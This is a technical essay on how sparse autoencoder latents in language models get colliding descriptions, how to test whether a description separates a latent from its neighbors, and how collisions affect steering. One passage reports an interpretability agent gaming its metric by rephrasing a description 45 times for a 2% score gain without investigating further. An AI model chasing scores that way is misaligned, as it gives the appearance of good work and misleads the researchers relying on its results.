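Even without any attempt to cheat, small differences in wording cause the penalty to miss many real collisions. Merging paraphrases before counting would help, though the result would then depend on the similarity threshold. He et al. used embeddings to look for descriptions that are too similar given how different the latents' decoder directions are. In a sample of 2,000 latents from Llama 3.1 8B, their mismatch measure was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 6.7% for Claude's, and 3.7% for their own trained explainer's.

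The adjustment also penalizes latents that really are near-copies of each other. Two such latents should share a description, but sharing it halves both scores. An explainer could raise the scores by inventing a difference between them.

Dividing the detection score by the cluster size can also rank descriptions wrongly, because chance performance scores 0.5, not zero. An accurate description that scores 0.95 and belongs to two latents gets an adjusted score of 0.475, which is lower than the 0.51 of a useless but unique description. Subtracting 0.5 before dividing would prevent this particular reversal, but it seems better to report the detection score and the cluster size separately, so that readers can see whether a description is inaccurate or merely shared.

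### Matching a description to its latent

People who search a dictionary usually start with a description and want to find its latent. An identification test directly measures whether the description is enough to do that. The judge gets one description and several sets of texts, for example five excerpts from the target latent and five from each of seven neighbors, and has to pick the target's set. With eight sets, random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. Researchers would repeat the test with new excerpts, shuffling the order of the sets each time in case the judge favors a particular position.

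No one seems to have published this test for sparse autoencoder descriptions, but it combines parts that others have tried. Its choice among several options resembles Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, and its sets of examples resemble those in Anthropic's sort evaluation.

Showing several texts from each latent has two advantages over McCann's pairs. A single short excerpt may not reveal what kind of document it came from, while five excerpts usually will. The test also works for nested latents. Even if the landmark latent and the Golden Gate Bridge latent both fire on every text about the bridge, only the landmark latent's set will include texts about the Eiffel Tower and Machu Picchu.

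If four of the eight latents have the description "plural nouns" and their texts all fit it, even a perfect judge would be right only 25% of the time. This is twice the rate of random guessing, so beating chance in this test does not rule out a collision. The wrong answers also show which neighbors the judge confuses with the target.

Researchers could also reverse the test and have the judge match one set of texts to one of several descriptions. This is easier in some cases because the judge can compare the descriptions. A judge that sees both "names of months" and "names of months in court filings" can assign the texts about dates of birth to the first, because the second doesn't fit. Someone who has only the description "names of months" can't make this comparison. The original test therefore better models a search that returns one result, while the reversed test is closer to reading through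 a list.

Accuracy at matching a description to its latent among eight candidates will overstate accuracy in a full dictionary. The test is informative only if the seven alternatives are the latents most easily confused with the correct one.

### A protocol

None of the published tests handles all of these problems, but parts of them can be combined fairly well. The numbers below are suggestions for a study of 500 latents from one dictionary.

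1. **Choosing latents.** Draw them at random, with equal numbers of rare and common ones. If some latents are of special interest, such as those with the largest effect on the model, report them separately.
2. **Choosing neighbors.** Use eight for each latent: three by decoder cosine, three by overlap of firing within excerpts, and two by description similarity. Latents with an identical description come first. McCann expects rankings to be similar whichever measure is used, and reporting the three groups separately would test this.
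3. **Checking the excerpts.** Run each excerpt through the model exactly as the judge will see it, because shortening a text can change which latents fire. Tian and colleagues found that many latents did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. They kept only latents that fired on at least 90% of these and for which they had found at least 15 examples. In dictionaries of a million latents, the two requirements excluded 79%. Checking individual excerpts avoids throwing out so many latents.
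4. **Removing co-firing texts.** For each pair of latents, drop every excerpt on which both fire, and record how many remain. If there are fewer than 20 for either latent, report the pair as nested or nearly identical and use the one-sided test or the identification test instead.
5. **Holding out examples.** The explainer and the judge should see texts from different documents. The two texts in a pair should come from the same part of each latent's range of firing strength, so that the judge isn't comparing a typical text with a borderline one. The texts should have no marked tokens, since Chen found that marks can give away the answer.
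6. **Judging.** Use a different model from the explainer, and repeat part of the test with a second judge. Give half a point for ties. Some studies, including *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), drop answers that the software can't read. Counting them as ties is safer, because a judge may be more likely to give an unusable answer when the description is vague.
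7. **Adding controls and a ceiling.** Repeat the test with a shuffled description and with the neighbor's description. Then run the sort evaluation on the same pairs of latents, using the same held-out texts as queries.

The test needs enough text pairs to make success by guessing unlikely. McCann's example uses eight neighbors and four pairs for each. A judge that guesses will get all four right one time in 16, so even a perfect result is weak evidence that a description separates the latent from that neighbor. With 20 pairs, a guessing judge would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of latents in a model of protein structure, uses 24 to 54 intruder trials per latent. It counts a latent as interpretable if the judge's accuracy reaches 50%, where chance is 20%. If the judge were guessing,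 a latent would pass at most one time in 1,000.

The description's score and the ceiling are most useful together. The cutoffs between high and low are a matter of judgment, but the four combinations call for different responses:

| Score with the description | Sort evaluation | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The description separates the two latents. | Keep it, if its detection score is also good. |
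| Near 0.5 | High | The examples show a difference that the description leaves out. | Write a new description. |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The latents may be near-copies, or the judge or the excerpts may be inadequate. | Try a stronger judge and longer excerpts, then compare the latents' effects on the output. |
| High | Near 0.5 | The description may point out a difference that is hard to see in the examples, or the test may contain a cue. | Check the control with a shuffled description. |

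If a description scores 0.65 against a neighbor and the sort evaluation scores 0.95, the description gives the judge a third of the advantage over chance that the examples do (0.15 out of 0.45). This ratio becomes very unstable as the sort evaluation's score approaches 0.5, so researchers should report both scores alongside the ratio.

The test takes a modest amount of compute. McCann estimates that 32 pairs would take about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, but this seems to count a detection score as one call to the judge. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts for each detection score, and 32 pairs contain only 64 texts.

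The larger test suggested here uses 8 neighbors, 20 pairs per neighbor and 2 texts per pair, which makes 320 judgments per latent, or 160,000 for 500 latents. Paulo and colleagues' price for Llama 70B works out to about $0.0003 per prompt, so the judging would cost about $47 if each text had its own prompt. The sort evaluation would cost at least as much again, because the judge reads two sets of examples and writes out its reasoning. Running both on a dictionary of a million latents would cost roughly $200,000, so a random sample is the realistic choice.

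## Does showing the explainer a latent's neighbors make descriptions more distinct?

Most explainers receive texts from one latent at a time, so they can't identify which details set it apart. The natural remedy is neighbor-aware prompting, which also shows the explainer examples or descriptions of neighboring latents and asks how the target differs. This will probably help in at least some cases, since a difference is much easier to describe when both sides are visible. However, nobody seems to have tested whether it makes collisions less common, and related methods have had mixed results in experiments.

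### How neighbor-aware prompting works

There is no standard procedure, but a careful version would have six steps:

1. Choose neighbors. Latents that already share the target's description come first, followed by the closest latents by decoder cosine and firing overlap. Keep a few of them back for testing.
2. Collect texts on which each neighbor fires, and drop those on which the target also fires.
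3. Divide all the texts into two groups from separate documents, one for the explainer and one for the judge.
4. Give the explainer the target's texts and the neighbors' texts as separate sets, with the firing tokens marked in each.
5. Ask what the target responds to that the neighbors do not. The answer should make sense to a reader who knows nothing about the neighbors, and "no clear difference" should be an acceptable answer.
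6. Test the new description on the judge's texts, against both the neighbors that the explainer saw and those it did not. An ordinary detection test on random texts then shows whether the description still covers the target's own range.

In the second step, the shared texts should be removed only from the neighbor's set, and the target's set should be an ordinary sample of its texts. Suppose the target fires on famous landmarks and its neighbor fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge. Texts about the bridge make both latents fire. If they stay in the neighbor's set, the explainer's description of the target will wrongly exclude the bridge. If they are also removed from the target's set, the explainer may write "famous landmarks other than the Golden Gate Bridge", which is just as wrong. Removing them only from the neighbor's set leaves that set empty, which is fine because the target has no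 exception to describe.

A shorter version of the prompt shows the explainer only the neighbors' descriptions, which take a few words each instead of a page of examples. This works badly when the neighbors share a description, which is the case that matters most. If three neighbors are all described as "plural nouns", the prompt indicates that the new description should be different, but not how the latent differs from those three.

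### Turning "plural nouns" into two descriptions

Take two invented latents, A and B, that both have the description "plural nouns". The explainer now sees their texts together, with the firing tokens in bold:

| Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|
| She bought three **lamps** for the hall. | **Lamps** with paper shades burn easily. |
| The trial lasted twelve **weeks**. | **Weeks** passed before anyone replied. |
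| Police interviewed two **witnesses**. | **Witnesses** often misremember faces. |

Either column alone would suggest "plural nouns". Together, they show the same three nouns in different positions, so the explainer might describe A as "plural nouns directly after a number" and B as "plural nouns at the start of a sentence".

The next step is to check A's description on 20 new pairs of texts, with one text from each latent in every pair. A correct choice earns one point and a tie earns half a point. "Plural nouns" fits all 40 texts, so a perfect judge would tie on every pair and the score would be 0.5. Suppose that with the new description, the judge prefers A's text in 17 pairs, ties in two and prefers the other text in one. The score is then 18/20, or 0.9.

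That score isn't enough to judge the description, because the explainer could have separated A from B just as well with "plural nouns in the middle or at the end of a sentence". A third latent, C, which the explainer never saw, might fire on plural nouns after words such as "several" and "many". In "The museum owns several lamps", C would fire on "lamps", which fits the description about position but not the one about numbers. Only a test against C shows which of the two descriptions of A is better.

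The detection test checks for the opposite mistake, a description that is too narrow. Suppose the new description misses the fifth of A's firings that come after phrases such as "both" and "a pair of", and wrongly fits a tenth of the random texts. A perfect judge would then get a balanced accuracy of (0.8 + 0.9)/2, or 0.85, well above the score of about 0.6 that "plural nouns" would probably get. A more distinctive description can therefore also be better by the usual measure, even when it is a little too narrow. For a latent with a rarer trigger, the broad description would already score near 1, so a narrower one that missed a fifth of the firings would score lower.

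### The missing experiment

When EleutherAI introduced neighbor scoring in 2024, it also expected neighbors to be an important way to make descriptions more precise, but left that for future work. No published study appears to have compared a dictionary's collision rate before and after neighbor-aware prompting, or reported whether such prompting helps a judge tell neighbors apart.

The closest available tool is in EleutherAI's delphi library. Its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, describes a contrastive explainer that puts firing and non-firing texts in the same prompt, so that the explainer is less likely to mention things that also occur where the latent doesn't fire. The sample settings allow up to 15 firing texts and 5 non-firing ones. The library uses this explainer automatically when the user asks for non-firing texts similar in meaning to the firing ones. The documentation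 gives no results.

Searching by meaning may or may not find a colliding latent's texts. For a latent that fires on Dart code, the most similar non-firing texts are probably about other programming languages, which is a useful contrast. But for latent A, the closest match to "The trial lasted twelve weeks" is probably another sentence about a trial. If that sentence has no plural noun, it can't show the explainer that "plural nouns" is too broad. Embeddings mostly capture topic, and many of the largest known collision clusters are about grammar.

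The relabeling prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same general idea, with ten firing and ten non-firing documents. Both examples show that researchers consider non-firing texts useful to an explainer, but they don't show that a neighbor's texts make the explainer's descriptions distinct.

An experiment to answer the question directly would be fairly simple. Take 500 latents from the collision clusters of one dictionary, and have the same explainer describe each of them again in four ways:

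- with the original prompt
- with random non-firing texts added
- with non-firing texts of similar meaning added
- with neighbors' texts added

The first condition is necessary because an explainer may write "plural nouns" in one run and "nouns in the plural" in the next, which breaks up some exact matches without adding any information. The comparison with random texts shows whether the explainer needs neighbors or whether any contrasting texts would work. All three prompts with added texts should be the same length, and the judge should test the descriptions on neighbors that the explainer didn't see.

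### Similar sentences and structured descriptions

Ma and colleagues test descriptions on similar sentences, not on the texts of named neighbors, so a description can pass and still match another latent's. They also have the explainer break each description into components using a structured format, and refine it over repeated rounds using a tree-based method. They do this partly because existing descriptions tend to ignore polysemanticity. An explainer could describe a latent that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles with one component for each, instead of one phrase that covers both.

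Ma and colleagues report that both changes improve the quality of descriptions. A format with components might help with collisions, because if the kind of word and its context were separate components, "plural nouns" would leave the context visibly empty. But they report an improvement in quality, not distinctness, so the result supports neighbor-aware prompting only indirectly.

### Training an explainer on its own mistakes

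He and colleagues come closest to comparing collision rates, but they give their explainer neither a latent's neighbors nor the texts that activate it. Instead, they insert the latent's decoder direction into the explainer's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt, and the explainer learns to turn that vector into words.

Training starts with Neuronpedia's default descriptions. Two rounds of direct preference optimization then train the explainer to prefer descriptions whose generated texts strongly activate the latent. The rejected description in each pair is usually the best of the candidates that are clearly worse than the preferred one, so it is often plausible too. But both describe the same latent, so the explainer never learns what distinguishes that latent from others.

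He and colleagues measured how often a model given a latent's description writes texts that make the latent fire, testing two layers in each of three models. Averaged over the six layers, the success rate was 27% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions from GPT-4o-mini, 43% for descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 49% for the trained explainer's. The three rank in the same order on their measure of overly similar descriptions.

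By both measures, Claude's descriptions account for about three-quarters of the improvement over the default ones, without any special training. A stronger explainer may therefore prevent many collisions even if it is shown only one latent at a time. Giving neighbors' texts to a new model and comparing the results with old GPT-4o-mini descriptions would make much of the new model's effect look like an effect of the neighbors.

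Some latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts, and an explainer that works from decoder directions also has trouble telling these apart. The closer the two directions are, the less information it has to distinguish the latents, and if the directions were identical, it would get the same input for both. The measure of similar descriptions would miss this problem, because it only includes latents with similar descriptions and dissimilar decoder directions. Neighbor-aware prompting should have its biggest advantage with pairs whose directions nearly match, because it uses the texts they fire on, which differ.

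### Agents that test their own descriptions

Another approach is to let a language model run experiments on a latent before settling on a description. *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several candidate descriptions over multiple rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar agent. For each candidate, it writes 12 texts that should make the latent fire and 12 matched texts that should not, then runs them all through the model. It scores the candidates on seven metrics, looks at the weakest ones, and proposes revisions.

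A description written in one step was compared with up to four revisions written by the same model. A revision ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With four revisions and one original, a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good and ranked at random. The agent can stop early, which lowers that baseline, and the candidates are not independent of each other. Even so, the win rates are weak evidence that a typical revision beats the original.

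One of their case studies is more convincing. For a latent in an early layer of a Gemma 2 model, the original description was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All four revisions added that the text is in informal French. This kind of detail distinguishes a latent from others on the same topic, and the agent found it without seeing any neighbors.

The agent can only use matched texts to test differences it thinks of. An agent that has never seen latent B has no particular reason to try plural nouns at the start of a sentence. A neighbor's texts would supply such cases, so the two methods could work well together. The agent could find a possible difference in the neighbor's texts, then test it with matched texts.

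Parkhamchuk and Payne reported less encouraging results in a LessWrong post. Their agent could write pairs of texts that differed in only one respect, look for counterexamples, and add a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to see what changed. In one case, it tested sentences about music videos and found that a latent responded to recorded evidence, not to "video" in general. But over 27 latents from Gemma 2 2B, its descriptions averaged 81.6% across three scores, compared with 83.8% for delphi's ordinary descriptions.

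The agent also had an incentive to chase its score. For one latent, it rephrased a description 45 times to gain 2%, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several prompting strategies and kept the highest-scoring description did better than either the agent or delphi. These scores don't test a description against neighboring latents, so the experiment can't show whether the agent's descriptions were more distinctive. It does show that contrasting texts don't reliably raise the usual scores.

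Similarly, EleutherAI found in 2024 that adding firing strengths, step-by-step reasoning or the words that a latent promotes did not significantly improve scores. The explainer, a compressed version of Llama 3 70B, tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vague descriptions. Current models probably handle long prompts better, but a prompt with neighbors' texts contains many more irrelevant details than one with only the target's texts, so vague descriptions could still be a problem.

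### A warning from image models

The most thorough comparison of contrasting examples comes from image models. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) gave a language model images on which a latent fires, along with contrast images chosen in different ways. They tested each description on new images. The table gives the F1 scores (in percent) with GPT-4.1 as the explainer. Random guessing would score about 50.

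| Contrast images | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images (two methods) | 58.6 and 59.7 | 64.1 and 63.4 | 61.7 and 61.8 |
| Generated to differ in one concept | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

The generated images come from a model meant to change one concept and leave everything else alone. They worked best for faces, where many concepts, such as glasses or a hat, take up a small part of the picture. They worked worse than random images for tissue slides and satellite images, where a concept such as "open water" can take up the whole picture and it isn't clear what its opposite would look like. The benefit for faces also depended on the explainer. With Qwen3-VL, random images scored higher than generated ones (66.9 vs. 64.7).

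With GPT-4.1, using similar real images as contrasts led to worse descriptions than using no contrast images on every dataset, which is the most worrying result for neighbor-aware prompting. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images that differ only in the relevant concept are rare. A similar image may also differ in lighting, angle and many other ways, and the explainer can easily pick the wrong difference.

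Neighboring latents could cause the same trouble, since their texts also differ from the target's in many ways. But the study's contrast images were near matches for particular pictures and did not come from neighboring latents. The judge also didn't have to tell similar latents apart, so a description earned no credit for making that possible. The study is a good reason not to assume that closer contrasts are better, but it doesn't show that neighbors' texts would fail.

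### Is the difference real?

An explainer that has to name a difference can always find one. Suppose it notices 1,000 details that have nothing to do with either latent, such as whether a text mentions a city, and that each detail appears in half of all texts. It sees ten texts from each latent. A given detail will appear in at least eight of the target's ten texts with probability 56/1024, and in at most two of the neighbor's ten with the same probability. The expected number of details that do both is

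$$1000 \times \left(\frac{56}{1024}\right)^2 \approx 3$$

so about three irrelevant details would look like a strong difference. With 20 texts from each latent and the same proportions (at least 16 and at most 4), the expected number falls to about 0.03. Real details are neither independent nor equally common, but the calculation shows why a handful of examples is risky.

*how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, a LessWrong post about a small experiment, illustrates the danger even without neighbors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described 40 latents from a Gemma 3 27B dictionary, using the five texts on which each fired most strongly. On the next ten texts, the descriptions scored close to chance. One description mentioned Redbubble, an online marketplace, because the top three texts did. The fourth text seemed to be from a honey seller's website, and the eighth was about an Indian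 bandit.

Testing descriptions on new texts is a good way to catch details that fit the original sample only by chance, because a detail unrelated to the latents will score about 0.5 on new texts. The test should include weaker activations as well as strong ones, or it may confirm a description that holds only for the latent's strongest activations.

Near-copies are a harder case, because there is no real difference to find. Choosing neighbors by decoder cosine will often produce such pairs. Permission to answer "no clear difference" may help, but language models often avoid such answers. Researchers could measure this tendency with a control that splits one latent's texts at random into two sets and presents them to the explainer as two latents. Any difference the explainer reports would be invented. If it reports one for 40 of 100 such pairs, its answers about real pairs need a lot of checking.

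### Will the descriptions be usable?

A description can also become too dependent on the neighbors that the explainer saw. "Plural nouns in the middle or at the end of a sentence" is sensible when the only alternative is latent B, but it seems odd on a latent's page. Worse, an explainer might write "like the other plural-noun latent, but later in the sentence", which means nothing on its own. The prompt can tell the explainer to avoid such references, but checking whether a description is too tailored to the neighbors shown requires a test with neighbors that the explainer didn't see.

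Neighbors left out of the prompt may be less of a problem than the ones in it. In EleutherAI's test, judges did better as the neighbors got more distant, so a description that separates a latent from its closest neighbors may well separate it from the others. But which neighbors are closest depends on how distance is measured, and only a search of the descriptions would be sure to identify latents A and B as neighbors.

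More precise descriptions may also be harder to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked human experts to describe the same 27 latents, with careful attention to edge cases and effects on the model's output. The experts' descriptions scored 58.0% on detection, compared with 85.1% for delphi's. For one latent, delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while the experts' description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

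Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confuse the judge, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger judge might do better. The experts' description also mentions "so far", so it is strange that it did so badly. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Delphi's descriptions were typically longer than the agent's, and one was 89 words long when 14 would have been enough. Zhang and Wang's longer descriptions also did slightly better than their shorter ones.

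One compromise is to store both a short label for browsing and a sentence about what sets the latent apart. Several latents could still share a label such as "plural nouns", but the sentences would help a reader choose between them. This only helps if websites and search tools show both. Some latents have no clear trigger in the text, and describing their effect on the output may distinguish them better than comparing texts.

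### Relabel everything or repair the clusters?

Someone with an existing dictionary could describe every latent again with neighbor-aware prompts, or rewrite only the descriptions that collide. The second option is cheaper, but most research groups could afford either. EleutherAI's prompt contained about 400 tokens of instructions and 570 tokens of examples, and a million descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $3,400 in July 2024. Adding the same number of examples from each of three neighbors would bring the prompt to about 2,700 tokens and the cost to roughly $8,400. If a fifth of the latents collide, rewriting only the colliding descriptions would cost about $1,700.

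With an agent, the difference is much larger. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, so running it on a million latents would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million, and repairing only a fifth of them would still cost $78,000 to $340,000. It would make sense to try a single neighbor-aware prompt first and use an agent only for the latents that still share a description.

Repair saves less work as the collision rate rises. In McCann's corpus, 82.1% of latents share a description, so repairing them all would be nearly as much work as starting again.

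Another advantage of repair is that it leaves most descriptions unchanged. Researchers cite latents by their descriptions, so changing all of them would make older work harder to follow. But repair also leaves many bad descriptions in place. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 19 of 50 delphi descriptions inadequate, including "short substrings" for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u". An incorrect description like this may well be unique, and a search for collisions would then miss it. Relabeling everything would at least give the explainer another chance to describe these latents correctly.

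Anyone who repairs a cluster should rewrite all its descriptions together. If latent A's description becomes "plural nouns directly after a number" and latent B's stays "plural nouns", a count of identical descriptions will no longer include the pair, even though B's description still fits both latents.

Comparing pairs of latents isn't enough for large clusters. An explainer would need at least seven yes-or-no details, such as whether the noun refers to people, to give each of the 101 "plural nouns" latents its own description, because six details allow only 64 combinations. Comparing each latent with one neighbor might reveal only one or two of these details. Examples from all 101 latents would take up about 57,000 tokens, which current models can read in one prompt, though probably not with equal attention to all of it. The explainer may do better if it sorts the latents into a few groups,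 describes what separates the groups, and repeats the process within each group.

The new descriptions can also duplicate ones outside the cluster. "Plural nouns directly after a number" might already describe a latent that the original search correctly left out, so the search has to cover the whole dictionary again after each round of repair. Some clusters will remain because their members are near-copies. Those latents can keep their shared description, with a note that lists the others and the evidence that they are near-copies.

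## How do collisions affect steering and search by description?

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, to push the text toward some topic or style. With a sparse autoencoder, the simplest method is to add a latent's decoder direction $d_i$ to the activation $x$:

$$x' = x + \lambda d_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a stronger push. Many researchers instead clamp the latent, fixing its value at $\alpha$ on every token. This adds $(\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i$ to the activation, so it also moves the activation along the decoder direction. In Anthropic's best-known example, turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge.

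To find a latent for steering, people typically search the descriptions for a concept and try one of the top results. Suppose a search for "apology" returns five latents, all described as "expressions of apology". The descriptions give no reason to prefer one over another. The choice doesn't matter if all five make the model apologize in the same way, but steering with one might produce customer-service emails and steering with another might produce rejection letters, while the other three have no noticeable effect.

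If only two of the five have the desired effect, a random choice works 40% of the time. Trying two different latents raises the chance of finding one that works to 70%, and trying three raises it to 90%. A collision is therefore a minor nuisance for a person who tests several latents, but a serious problem for an automated system that always steers with the top result.

### Do latents with the same description steer alike?

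No published study appears to have steered separately with several latents that share a description and reported how much the results varied. The closest evidence is mixed.

Latents can have similar effects. The determiner latents from earlier, for "the" and possessives, changed one word's score in nearly the same way. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three latents, nicknamed F-phil, F-disc and F-wonder, that all seem to steer the model toward the same content. Their decoder directions are almost unrelated, with cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. The nicknames suggest that these latents have different descriptions and so aren't a collision, but the example shows that comparing decoder cosines can miss latents with similar effects.

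In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered with many latents at once. The usual approach ranks latents by how differently they fire on examples of wanted and unwanted behavior, then uses the top ones. Liu and colleagues replaced some of these with close neighbors of the highest-ranked latents, giving less weight to neighbors with a lower decoder cosine.

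On a task that makes Gemma 2 2B's output less toxic, this raised the success rate by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points over the usual approach, depending on the ranking method. It did 2.0 to 6.1 points better than filling the same places with random latents from the candidate pool, so neighbors seem to help. But on the same model and task, one of the ranking methods had a success rate of 73.8% in the main results and 68.6% in this experiment, so I would not put much weight on gains of a point or two.

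Some latents in this experiment have nearly interchangeable descriptions on Neuronpedia. Latent 12100 is described as "profanity and strong negative emotions", and latent 8862 as "strong negative emotions or reactions towards people, behaviors, or ideas". Both are neighbors of latent 16812, "expressions of strong frustration or anger". Someone searching for "anger" could reasonably choose any of the three. Liu and colleagues argue that such latents have comparable effects, but they tested sets of latents, so the results don't show the effect of each latent alone.

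Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and politics, one at a time, and measured changes in its answers to multiple-choice questions. Two of the latents have similar descriptions, "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance". Both reduced measured bias in all nine categories of one test, but the neutrality latent may have slightly reduced the model's accuracy on that test, while the other did not. One pair is weak evidence, especially with only ten sampled answers per question, but it illustrates how latents with the same main effect could differ in their side effects.

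The same experiment shows that a latent's description can be a poor predictor of its effect. Turning up a latent for pro-life views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points over the range tested, while turning up a latent about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points.

A fair comparison between colliding latents also has to account for how each latent's steering effects vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that these effects can vary with the prompt and sometimes oppose the intended direction. They can also vary with strength: in *Steering grids*, one direction is associated with disclaimers near its normal level and contemplative text at a much higher level. Researchers who tested two latents on one prompt at one strength could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the latents.

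### Describing latents by their effects

A description of the texts on which a latent fires does not directly describe the effect of steering with it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two methods of describing that effect instead.

The cheaper one, VocabProj, multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

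$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector as the model does before its final step. The result $w$ has one number per token in the vocabulary, and the explainer writes a description from the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values. The other method, TokenChange, clamps the latent at a high value on 32 random text excerpts and records which tokens' scores change most on average. The explainer then describes those tokens.

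To test a description, the researchers steered the model with the latent it described and with two other latents chosen at random. For each latent, the model wrote 12 short texts, from three prompts at four steering strengths. The researchers set the strengths so that all three latents changed the model's next-token probabilities by similar amounts. A judge then picked the set of texts that best matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

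For latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the main activation vector that runs through the model), the judge was right 49.2% of the time with ordinary descriptions, 56.5% with VocabProj, and 54.9% with TokenChange. Combining ordinary and output-based descriptions raised the judge's accuracy to about 66%. Output-based descriptions alone were somewhat worse at predicting which texts make a latent fire.

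This is good evidence that output-based descriptions are more useful for steering. But the test doesn't show that they separate latents whose ordinary descriptions collide, because the judge compares the target with two random latents. If ten latents in a dictionary of 65,536 share a description, the chance that the two random latents include one of the other nine is about 1 in 3,600. Random texts cause the same weakness in detection scoring. The test would be much more informative if the alternatives were latents with the same ordinary description as the target.

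Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents, all of which had passed both of their tests. The results suggest how often output-based descriptions might resolve a collision:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of latents | Likely effect on collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | The output-based description adds little. |
| Output-based description is broader | 23% | It may match even more latents. |
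| Each describes a different aspect | 23% | The combination may separate latents that share one of the descriptions. |
| No clear relation | 13% | The combination may also separate them, if both descriptions are accurate. |

In one example, a latent fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war". If another latent fired on similar text but promoted words about prices, their ordinary descriptions might collide, but their output-based descriptions would not.

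Output-based descriptions also collide. Like He and colleagues' explainer, VocabProj uses only the decoder direction, so it has trouble separating latents whose directions almost match. TokenChange has a similar problem, because clamping two such latents at the same value produces nearly the same change. Distinguishing these latents therefore depends on their ordinary descriptions.

For many latents, the promoted tokens have no clear theme. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found a coherent group of output tokens for about a quarter of latents in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The exact shares depend on the paper's cutoffs, but output tokens probably do little to distinguish latents in Llama's early layers.

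When a latent's tokens were coherent, they predicted a real effect. Liu and Deng removed latents one at a time and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison latents without coherent tokens.

### Choosing a latent by testing it

Another option is to measure each candidate's effect before steering with it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, introduced a cheap test that needs only one run of the model per latent. They take the 20 tokens that the decoder direction should promote most, as in VocabProj, and steer the model strongly on the prompt "In my experience,". For the token among the 20 that ranks highest in the model's predictions, they calculate

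$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the value of $P$ with steering minus its value without steering.

A latent in an early layer of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and appears to promote it, but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in a later layer that promotes "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about a girl's hair. The description "the word 'primary'" might be accurate for the first latent, but it would be a poor reason to steer with that latent.

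Arad and colleagues then used AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply. The table shows the average AxBench score for Gemma 2 9B after the team discarded latents with low output scores.

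| Latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07. Discarding weak latents still helped considerably, but AxBench pairs each concept with a particular latent, so the filter seems to raise the average by dropping concepts whose latents don't work, not by finding better latents for the same concepts. The experiment doesn't test whether the output score picks the best of five "expressions of apology" latents, which someone choosing among them needs to know.

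The output score would still be a sensible first step for a collision cluster. Scoring all 101 "plural nouns" latents would take 101 short steered runs, plus one unsteered run for each of the two models. But a high score means only that a latent promotes its own top tokens, so the user also has to check that those tokens fit the goal.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a broader filter. It clamps each candidate latent, adds up the changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and discards the latent if the total is below 0.01. Even among the remaining latents, the strength needed for steering varied widely. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of those at layer 20 and 46% of those at layer 36 did not respond within the tested range. Two latents with the same description might therefore have the same effect at different strengths, and a test at one strength would wrongly suggest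 that only one of them works.

Measuring the effect of steering directly also avoids relying on when a latent fires. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a coefficient that researchers calculate from activations, to find latents relevant to a task, to the effect of steering. Among latents with the largest coefficients, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the size of the steering effect. These coefficients also had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of task-latent pairs, so a latent that seems to promote a behavior can suppress it.

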